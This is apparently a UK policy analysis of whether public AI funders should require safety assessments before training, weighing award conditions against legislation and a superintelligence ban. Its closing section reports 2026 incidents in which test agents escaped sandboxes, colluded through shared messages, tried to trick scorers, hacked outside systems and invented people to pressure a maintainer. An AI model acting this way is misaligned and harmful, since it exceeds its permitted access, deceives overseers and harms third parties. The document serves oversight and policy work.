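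A newer worry is that companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run AISI, wrote to Burnham about this in late November, warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). A check at release would come even later. Developers usually apply for an award before the training run, however, and are already describing their plans to a public body, so asking about danger at that point adds little work.

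However, an assessment before training can only judge plans, and the same letter gives reason to doubt such judgements. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, and that existing methods have "significant limitations". If AISI's specialists cannot vouch for the methods, a form that a start-up fills in before training can prove little.

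An assessment might even do harm if a developer showed it to customers as though it were a safety certificate, or if officials stopped paying attention once they had filed it. An MP in the Commons debate made the related argument that tests built around expected outcomes "cannot be relied on", because an AI system may give different answers to the same question.

The risk of false comfort is a strong objection to any assessment that ends in a pass. The objection is weaker if the assessment records what the developer does not know, lists the results that would halt training and requires a report if they occur. Publishing at least a summary would let outsiders spot mistakes. The argument from timing therefore favours scrutiny that starts before a large run and continues through it. It gives less support to a veto before training, when the assessor knows least and could easily block a harmless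 project or pass a dangerous one.

### Consistency

Peers and MPs have asked ministers several times what assessment they have made of superintelligent AI. In November 2025 Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had conducted a risk assessment of superintelligent AI's effect on national security. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd did not say whether it had. She replied that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that AISI was building an evidence base. In December Lord Robathan asked about the risks in general, and the answer recorded by Parallel Parliament again described AISI's role without citing an assessment. On the same day Narayan wrote that loss of control "warrants close attention". He pointed to AISI's Alignment Project, which, according to Parallel Parliament, distributes up to £15 million for research on making AI systems follow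 human values.

In the Lords on 3 February, Baroness Berger asked what assessment ministers had made of when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another peer asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law under which developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model. Leong answered that the government "must do more" and listed an investment fund called the Sovereign AI Unit, skills training and help for small firms (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

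Burnham was much more direct on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham replied by reading from the AISI letter, which expressed a "highly uncertain" belief that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

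He then proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office. None of the four principles mentions public investment or supercomputers, but the second and third describe much of what a safety condition on awards would require. If the government wants developers in every country to accept independent checks, it could start with the developers it funds.

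Ministers have a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was talking about the leading AI companies, not a small British firm with a million GPU-hours. The government is also spending heavily on safety, with another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Narayan could say that this spending is how he honours the "overriding priority" of public safety, as he called it in a letter to Byrne (Narayan, 2026), and that the fund has a separate purpose.

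That answer works for most of the portfolio but not for Ineffable. The state's own investors took the company's talk of "superintelligence" seriously. Josephine Kant, head of ventures at Sovereign AI, said that very few founders could "credibly set out to build a superlearner" and that David Silver was one of them. The bank's George Mills called superintelligence one of the most significant opportunities in AI. A chance of success good enough to justify buying shares also justifies asking what would happen if the company succeeded. Officials may have asked this during due diligence, but the bank's announcement of the investment does not mention safety.

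## The case for a law on all developers, or a ban on superintelligence, instead

Most parliamentarians and campaigners who want tighter control of AI have not asked for conditions on awards. Some want a law that binds every developer, whoever pays for the training, and can object that conditions on awards would cover too few companies. Others want to ban superintelligence and can object that conditions would permit developers to build it. If they are right that nobody should, no safety assessment could justify spending public money on it.

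### Promises and bills

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year included a similar commitment. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used this power.

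Ministers sometimes cite two other bills in their answers. Westminster Brief records that the minister pointed to a regulation for growth Bill when the Lords discussed AI legislation in July. On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it toughens the rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Nothing in the government's description of the bill would require a developer to assess a model before training it.

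A minister told the Lords in February that the government would legislate "where necessary" but "carefully", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Narayan used nearly the same wording in October. In June Lord Holmes called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", and argued that innovators and investors needed it as much as citizens did (Hansard).

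### Duties on every developer

The main argument for a law is that it would cover all developers, including the leading firms, which don't need a British award, and well-funded start-ups that turn one down because of its terms. A law would also be fairer, because award conditions impose paperwork on companies that accept free compute but not on their privately funded rivals.

A regulator would also be more independent than a funder. Sovereign AI owns shares in developers and gains if they train better models sooner, so it may be slow to tell one of them to stop. A regulator with no shares in developers would avoid that conflict. Another public funder has already faced a complaint about conflicting interests, though it concerned one person's two jobs, not safety checks. In her September letter, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford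 planned to take a lobbying role with Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI.

A funding condition and a law also differ in how they can be enforced. A funder can stop paying, withdraw computing time or ask for its money back. Parliament could create fines and a power to halt a training run, and apply both to companies that never sought an award.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the fullest recent case for legislation. It began a long-term inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails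 for growth*, in which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework and makes recommendations on each:

1. no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no statutory powers to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. insufficient controls on training, internal deployment and containment
5. no safety evidence before release
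6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. insufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. insufficient protection for whistleblowers

The fourth gap matters most for awards because it covers the period that an award pays for. Containment means keeping a model inside the limits its developer has set, for example during a test. The committee wants containment to be "enforceable". At present, a developer whose model escapes from a test has broken its own rules, and perhaps computer misuse law, but no rule written for AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks emerge "during AI development itself".

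An award agreement could help with several of these gaps by having the companies that sign it promise access, outside verification, limits on training and internal use, safety evidence and prompt incident reports. It could do little about the others, because a funder cannot decide for the whole country how much harm is acceptable, stop a model running on a company's own machines, or give a whistleblower a statutory right.

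A contract with British start-ups isn't enough to verify safety at other developers. On 30 November Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A law could limit what any developer may withhold, while an award condition could do so only for developers that want the award.

The committee doesn't treat legislation as sufficient either. It proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would come closest to a compulsory safety assessment, because a developer could hardly show that it had tried to prevent harm without first considering what harm was likely. Neither the ten gaps nor the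 five approaches mention public investment or supercomputer time.

### The limits of a British law

The committee admits that the American and Chinese firms behind most of the leading models are "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament could set terms for supplying those models in Britain, but the terms would apply only after training, and Parliament could do very little about a training run in Texas. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which British officials cannot recall. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention, which it hopes Britain can help to secure in 2027.

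So for training, a law would add less to award conditions than its supporters might expect. It would mainly extend the rules to companies that train models in Britain with private money. That is still worth having, because it could cover work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and at any British start-up rich enough not to need the fund.

The more developers a law covers, the less need there would be for award conditions. The law promised in 2024 concerned a "handful of companies", and very few award recipients would be among them. If Parliament passed it, most of the fund's companies would have no new duties, and a condition on the award would still be the only way to require an assessment from them. A cross-sector law of the kind Lord Holmes wants would also cover small developers. The funder could then accept the statutory assessment in place of its own, so that companies would not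 have to do the work twice.

Someone who wants a law might still oppose conditions, fearing that ministers would cite them as proof of having acted. That could happen, since ministers have often answered calls for legislation by describing AISI's work. But conditions that bind a few dozen start-ups would be a weak excuse for not regulating OpenAI and Google. Conditions might also help the people drafting a law, who would learn from applications what a developer can and cannot say about a model before training it.

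### Harms that AI already causes

Rights groups want a law too, but for different reasons. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, the leaders of ten organisations, including Privacy International, JUSTICE and Big Brother Watch, asked Burnham for an AI bill. They described harms that people suffer now, such as systems that led to Black people being denied housing and welfare, and AI tools used without proper scrutiny in decisions about refugees. They asked for five things:

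- mandatory obligations at every stage of an AI system's life
- a ban on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights
- an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights
- no exemptions that would weaken these protections

The letter draws on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examines weaknesses in existing protections during design and development as well as after deployment. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee also wants a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott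 (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

These demands would widen a safety assessment rather than replace it. A form that covered only pathogens and cyberattacks would miss Rough's example of a diagnostic tool that is less effective for minority ethnic groups because of biased training data. Health is one of Sovereign AI's focus areas, so an applicant could easily be building such a tool. A developer can also say before training whose records are in the data, which is much easier than predicting whether the finished model will be good at hacking.

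But many of the harms described in the letter happen when a council, a landlord or a government department uses a system to make decisions about people. The company that trained the model may not know about that use, and an award agreement signed years earlier would seldom cover it. The rights groups are correct that only a law can address those harms.

### The government's replies, and what a funder can do meanwhile

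Governments normally reply to a select committee's report within two months, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027. The reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, and Open Rights Group complained about the delay.

The closest thing to a reply so far came on 30 November, when Byrne told Burnham that his four principles for an international agreement echoed the committee's report. Burnham said that even people in the AI companies had become worried about the lack of guardrails, but he announced no bill on frontier AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He hopes that the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency next year, and AISI will publish proposals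 for international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

Even if the G20 agrees, Parliament would probably have to pass a law before the compact could bind a British company. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. A funder that waits for a law therefore can't know when one will pass.

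The AI Security Institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop best practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards. Until Parliament legislates, Sovereign AI and UKRI could write the relevant parts of that practice into their award agreements, which would make them binding on recipients but leave them voluntary for everyone else. The agreements could also provide that each term lapses once a statute covers the same requirement, so that conditions written in a hurry don't stay in force longer than they are needed.

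### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of an "extinction risk" from such systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel presented it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a brief speech in the Commons to introduce a bill. Stan reported that it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also create monitoring and control powers.

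Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement. Lord Hunt, who thanked ControlAI for its help, had already asked ministers in January about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Hansard.

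The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was set for Friday 13 November. Reports of any debate that day are hard to find, which would be normal because Ten Minute Rule bills usually come late in the Friday queue, and when time runs out a single MP can block one by calling "object". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had noted that such bills usually have little chance without government backing, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. The only bill Burnham promised to pass in his 30 November announcement was the one on cyber security.

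Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. He has also joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", so he evidently sees no conflict between regulating powerful AI and banning superintelligence.

The signatories did not discuss awards, but their position implies that a funder should refuse awards for developing superintelligence. A safety assessment is useful if some answers would make it reasonable to go ahead. If nobody knows how to control an AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a failure could be irreversible, no honest answer would be good enough, and a long assessment would only make a bad decision to fund the work look careful. AISI's doubts about today's safety techniques support the claim that nobody knows how to control such an AI, but they do not show that the techniques will fail.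 Rough notes that there is still debate about whether superintelligence is possible at all and whether it would be impossible to control.

A ban is also difficult to apply in practice, because superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do, but the ban has to stop the developer before the system is finished. Somebody must therefore examine the plan, including its data, compute and training method, and judge whether it could lead to a forbidden system. This is effectively a safety assessment, with refusal as one possible result. Supporters of a ban should therefore welcome a short screening of every award, but they must reject the next step in the milder proposals, which lets the funder pay even after an alarming assessment.

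A public funder that followed Sobel's principle would not have bought shares in Ineffable Intelligence, which the state's own co-investor calls an "AI superintelligence company". Now that the state owns those shares, a ban might wipe out much of their value, which gives the government a small financial reason to hope that no ban passes. The stake is trivial in a national budget, but awkward to hold while negotiating an international agreement on the same technology.

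Until Parliament decides, a funder could adopt a narrow exclusion of its own. It could refuse computing time for any training run in which AI systems design and train their successors without a person approving each step, and for any run whose developer cannot explain how to stop it. This would be better than a rule based on the word "superintelligence", which a company could delete from its application. Sobel's supporters would think the exclusion too weak. But Burnham has already said that humans must always keep control of AI, so his government could adopt the exclusion without changing its position on the ban.

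## How much an award buys: computing time, ownership and influence

Assessing the safety of an award is mostly a formality if a million GPU-hours can't train anything dangerous, and the state has little leverage if a founder can ignore its shareholding. Three awards from 2026 are tests of both points. Ineffable Intelligence had over a billion dollars from other investors, Cosine needed the state's computing time to train its model, and Potential Sciences is building a specialised chemistry model.

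### Ineffable Intelligence, Cosine and Potential Sciences

Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion funding round on 27 April. Muvija M of Reuters reported that two American firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion. The British Business Bank put in $20 million. Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment without giving the sum or the stake, and said that it also supported start-ups, including Ineffable, with supercomputer time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable still had no product in June.

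David Silver, the founder, plans to use reinforcement learning, which *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward that the developer sets. He wants to put agents inside simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said the result should "discover new forms of science or technology or government or economics for itself".

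Silver told WIRED that simulations would let his team see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. That is a way of testing agents, but it falls well short of a safety assessment because he named no serious harms and no result that would make him stop. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed said he had pressed Silver on safety and thought the approach might be safer because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. One could as easily argue the reverse, since a model trained on human writing at least picks up some human norms. Still, this private investor said publicly that he had asked about safety, whereas neither public investor mentioned it when announcing its investment.

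Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding tools, received computing time in April. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reported an award of 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and an option for the fund to invest in Cosine's next funding round. Startups Magazine valued the computing time at "millions of pounds", which implies at least £4 per GPU-hour. Cosine's model, Lumen Sovereign, is not finished. In July Cosine (2026) aimed to finish it by the end of the year, but the company now promises versions with 200 billion and one trillion parameters from the first quarter of 2027 (Cosine, *Sovereign AI you control*).

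Cosine has asked the public for views on Lumen's governance. Its paper *The Sovereign Frontier Model* says that large British institutions will help set Lumen's security requirements and governance standards. Security here mainly means customers' control over their data and where the model runs. Customers will be able to run Lumen "air-gapped", on machines with no outside connection. This protects their secrets but also prevents Cosine or AISI from noticing misuse. Cosine advertises its AI for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and a model that can do this can usually also find weaknesses to attack.

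On 5 November the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) announced that the fund had joined an eight-figure funding round for Potential Sciences and would also provide the company with AIRR time. It did not state the fund's share of the round or how many GPU-hours the company would get. Potential Sciences has rewritten quantum chemistry software, which calculates how molecules behave from the laws of physics, to run on GPUs. It wants to use the results to train AI for designing medicines. The ministers quoted talked about treatments and growth, but neither mentioned that better predictions about molecules might also help someone looking for a poison. Making one would still take a laboratory and considerable skill.

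### A million GPU-hours in FLOP

To compare these awards with legal thresholds, one has to convert GPU-hours into arithmetic operations. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gives Isambard-AI 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips, four fewer than the OECD's figure, a difference too small to matter. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it assumes a shortcut that developers rarely use in training. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of the maximum. The calculation is then:

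1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 30 per cent utilisation the estimate falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴, and at 50 per cent it rises to 1.8 × 10²⁴. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as much. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about two, but that does not affect the comparisons below.

Two laws provide reference points. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP.

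| | GPU-hours | FLOP | Days on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine's award | 0.5 million | 7 × 10²³ | 4 |
| Largest Sovereign AI award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| Largest award in UKRI's open call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| EU threshold | 7 million | 10²⁵ | 54 |
| All applications to Sovereign AI by June | 67 million | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 513 |
| California threshold | 70 million | 10²⁶ | 537 |

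The largest Sovereign AI award is about a seventh of the EU threshold and a seventieth of California's. If one company had received and used all the computing time that start-ups requested by June, it would still have been just below California's threshold.

A maximum award provides more than four times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. One academic team has used over half a million GPU-hours on a multilingual language model, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, so Cosine's award is about the size of one ambitious university project. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of Isambard-AI, told TechInformed that a latest-generation model "would take us a few weeks". Three weeks on the whole machine would provide about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is probably far less than the leading developers now use for their largest models.

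By the same arithmetic, Cosine's award may be too small to train Lumen from scratch. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. If a trillion-parameter model used all its parameters on every token, the award would cover only about 120 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train large models on many trillions. Cosine may have chosen a design that uses only a small part of the model at a time, or it may have computing time from elsewhere. It could also start from a model that someone else has published, though this would be hard to reconcile with its claim to be building a fully sovereign one. An assessor would need to know which, because a developer that starts from an existing model gets that model's abilities, including any dangerous ones, without using any of the awarded computing time.

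AIRR is due to grow twenty-fold by 2030, so these awards will probably look small for only a few years. A developer using all of a resource twenty times as powerful as Isambard-AI for one training run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and 10²⁶ in about four weeks, though nobody has said that a start-up will get that much.

### Why compute thresholds fit these companies poorly

Legislators chose compute thresholds with language models in mind. Language models have generally become more capable when trained on more text with more compute, and developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. FLOP is therefore an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but it works much less well for Ineffable and Potential Sciences.

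In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into producing experience. The model attempts a task and a simulator works out what happens before the software adjusts the model. UKTN (2026) explains that such systems generate, evaluate and learn from experience in real time, so training and inference (running the model) must be closely integrated. Anyone counting FLOP must decide whether to include failed attempts and the simulator's calculations. Running a model also tends to keep chips less busy than training it on text, so a million GPU-hours might yield far fewer operations than the calculation above suggests.

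A threshold is also difficult to apply to a system that never stops learning, because its training run has no final total to compare with the threshold. Silver told WIRED that he wants something that can "learn and learn and learn forever, without limit". Such a system would cross the threshold while it was still training, perhaps months after an assessor last examined it.

Past experience is also a poor guide to how much ability such a system gains from each unit of compute. NVIDIA, which is working with Ineffable on its training infrastructure, expects that the system may need new model designs and training algorithms. Stanciuc notes that Silver's earlier program AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It could only play board games, however much compute went into it. A system that learned equally well in a simulated economy or computer network would have abilities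 that extend beyond board games, even if it used less compute.

General ability is the wrong thing to measure in a chemistry model. The EU's presumption covers only general-purpose models, so a narrow model of molecules falls outside it at any size. More efficient code can also keep a model under a computing threshold. Hatem Helal, who runs Potential Sciences, says its code is 100 times more efficient, so that "a seed round buys what used to take a dedicated datacenter". If he is right, the new method needs only a hundredth of the computation and would fall far below a threshold set to catch the old one.

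If a funder copied either legal threshold into its award terms, it would exempt every recipient that trained a model using the award alone. A much lower threshold would make sense for large language models, and the funder could set it in GPU-hours, which the supercomputer's operators already count. For other systems, the funder would have to ask what the system is meant to do and what it will learn from.

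### The state's share of Ineffable

The bank's $20 million bought about 0.4 per cent of Ineffable, assuming that the $5.1 billion valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do. Sovereign AI's stake is undisclosed, but a plausible ceiling is the fund's limit at launch, which 150sec put at £20 million (roughly $27 million). Tech.eu reported that the fund's investments were generally between £5 million and £10 million. Even at £20 million, the two public bodies together would have invested $47 million, or about 4 per cent of the round, for 0.9 per cent of the company. Quartz (2026) reported that Nvidia invested at least $250 million, which would give it about 5 per cent of the company.

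A shareholder with less than 1 per cent can't demand much. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders need 5 per cent of the votes to make directors call a general meeting, and more than 25 per cent to block a change to the company's constitution. A smaller shareholder can read the annual accounts, vote, and go to court if the majority treats it unfairly, but these rights don't entitle it to see a training plan.

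Investors can negotiate further rights by contract, but those who lead a funding round usually get the strongest ones. The law firm Ashurst advised both the bank and the fund on the deal, so they may have negotiated jointly and obtained more rights than the size of their stakes suggests, though neither has said so.

The percentage will also shrink whenever Ineffable issues new shares that the state does not buy. Boardwave, a network for software executives, says the fund's deals may include a right of first refusal on later rounds, which could let the state maintain its percentage. But if Ineffable raised another $5 billion, the state would have to pay about $45 million to keep 0.9 per cent. That is more than three times Sovereign AI's current £10 million limit on a single investment.

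### Influence beyond the percentage

Tech.eu reported that James Wise, the fund's chair, has answered critics who think its investments are too small by saying that they could change a company's course. This is quite possible for a company the size of Potential Sciences. If the round came to £12 million, the fund might have supplied £1 million, making it one backer among many, or £10 million, without which the round could hardly have happened. The government could settle the question by publishing the amount the fund invested.

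Computing time may give the state more influence than shares do, because a company receives computing time gradually but gets a shareholder's money when the deal closes. Cosine would need about 81 days to use its award if it ran 256 chips around the clock, and the state could in principle stop the run on any of those days. The state's influence is greatest before training starts and almost disappears once the company has copied the finished model to its own machines. A funder that wants test results or access for AISI should therefore ask for them before it releases the last of the computing time.

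Cosine also has unusually few alternatives. It is selling a model trained entirely in Britain, so it can't rent chips abroad. Startups Magazine described the award as making such a model possible for the first time. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* goes further, claiming that without infrastructure on this scale "many companies simply cannot compete". The university runs the machine and so has reason to stress its importance, but the long queue to use it suggests that the claim is broadly true. The fund could therefore favour applicants with a credible safety plan and still allocate all of the supercomputer's time.

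The fund's option on Cosine's next funding round gives officials a second chance to negotiate, after they have seen how the company behaved during training. But it also gives the fund a financial interest in Lumen's success before it owns any shares, which could make it reluctant to interrupt the run.

None of this works for Ineffable. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was the company's "preferred cloud partner". Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable will build its "superlearners" on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, supplied through Google. If Ineffable spent a tenth of its funding round on computing at $5 per GPU-hour, it could buy 22 million hours, 22 times the largest Sovereign AI award. Losing the state's free hours would barely affect it. Google is in a far better position to make demands, because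 it is both a shareholder and the preferred supplier of computing power.

Early investors can sometimes gain influence through personal ties, whatever the size of their stake. The venture capital firm Flying Fish was among Ineffable's first investors, and by September one of its partners, Heather Gorham, had joined the company as a "cofounder", according to Kahn. The state invested later, alongside some of the world's richest technology investors, when Silver had little need for its money. To get a real say in how a company like this trains its models, the fund would have to invest before the large investors do, when the founders' plans are still vague and there is least to assess.

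The state can still ask Silver to show AISI how his agents behave in simulation, though it has no power to require this. He told WIRED that building a company focused on superintelligence is "a huge responsibility", and he has promised to give whatever he earns from his shares to charity. Given those statements, he might well agree, especially since he already plans to watch the agents himself and showing AISI would take little extra effort. If he refused, the bank and the fund would learn something useful before deciding whether to invest again.

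## Whether the risks of training can be assessed before training starts

An assessor cannot test a model before it is trained, but how much this matters depends on when the harm would happen. Rough points out that AI can cause harm at any point from development to use, and some of these harms are much easier to foresee than others.

### Harm during training, inside the company and after release

Some harm happens while the developer is training or testing the model. A model that only reads data and predicts the next item can do almost nothing to the outside world at this stage, because it has no means of acting. Agents are riskier because developers train them by letting them attempt tasks with real software, so a badly confined agent can damage other people's computers before training is over. An assessor can check most of the precautions in advance: which programs the agent can use, whether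 its machine connects to the internet, who watches the run and who can stop it.

Internal deployment is harder to judge. A developer can say beforehand what its staff will use the model for and who must approve each use, but not how the model will behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider use of the model inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored use by staff.

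Training can also create abilities that cause harm only after the model is released or stolen. A customer may misuse the model, or a thief may copy the weights and run them without safeguards. Before an award, an assessor can examine the release plan, the security of the weights and the training data. On 26 October AISI reported that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard for protein models with published weights, but that further training by someone else might undo it. The funder of a biology model should therefore ask about filtering before training starts, but should not rely on filtering alone if the developer plans to publish the weights.

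### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later.

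Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

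The attack came from models under test, but similar behaviour had begun during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June for several research models, one of which later drove the attack. Some training tasks needed files that the agents could not access. In May one agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and two weeks later agents were accessing the internet without permission. An internal team noticed in late May, but the managers who handled a related security alert in early July did not grasp how serious it was.

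OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating, probing of the company's systems and unauthorised sharing of data between agents had all increased during training. The training software had rewarded some of this behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. This is strong evidence that training can itself be dangerous, but it comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the training incidents, and Forlini (2026) reported on the day of publication that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

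Anthropic disclosed four cases, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public store that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The earliest case, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, then searched about 481 million records, including some from training, and found no other case as severe.

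In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. It could not find a single cause in training, and selective reasoning had not become more common as training went on. OpenAI found that bad behaviour increased during training and Anthropic did not, so an assessor cannot assume either pattern.

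The government's own testers at AISI also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 attempts. In the most serious attempt, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity went on for about three days before AISI's security staff noticed it. They then stopped the tests within an hour.

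Narayan (2026) gave the government's view in a written statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said all the incidents arose in "testing or development environments", and that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to respond to incidents involving agents. He announced no new duty to report such incidents, although Onwurah had raised the matter in her letter to him.

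His "almost certainly" is reasonable for Anthropic and AISI, which could have cut the internet connection. It is more optimistic for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox and did not know about the flaws the agents used. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A funder should therefore ask both how a developer built its sandbox and how it would notice if the sandbox failed.

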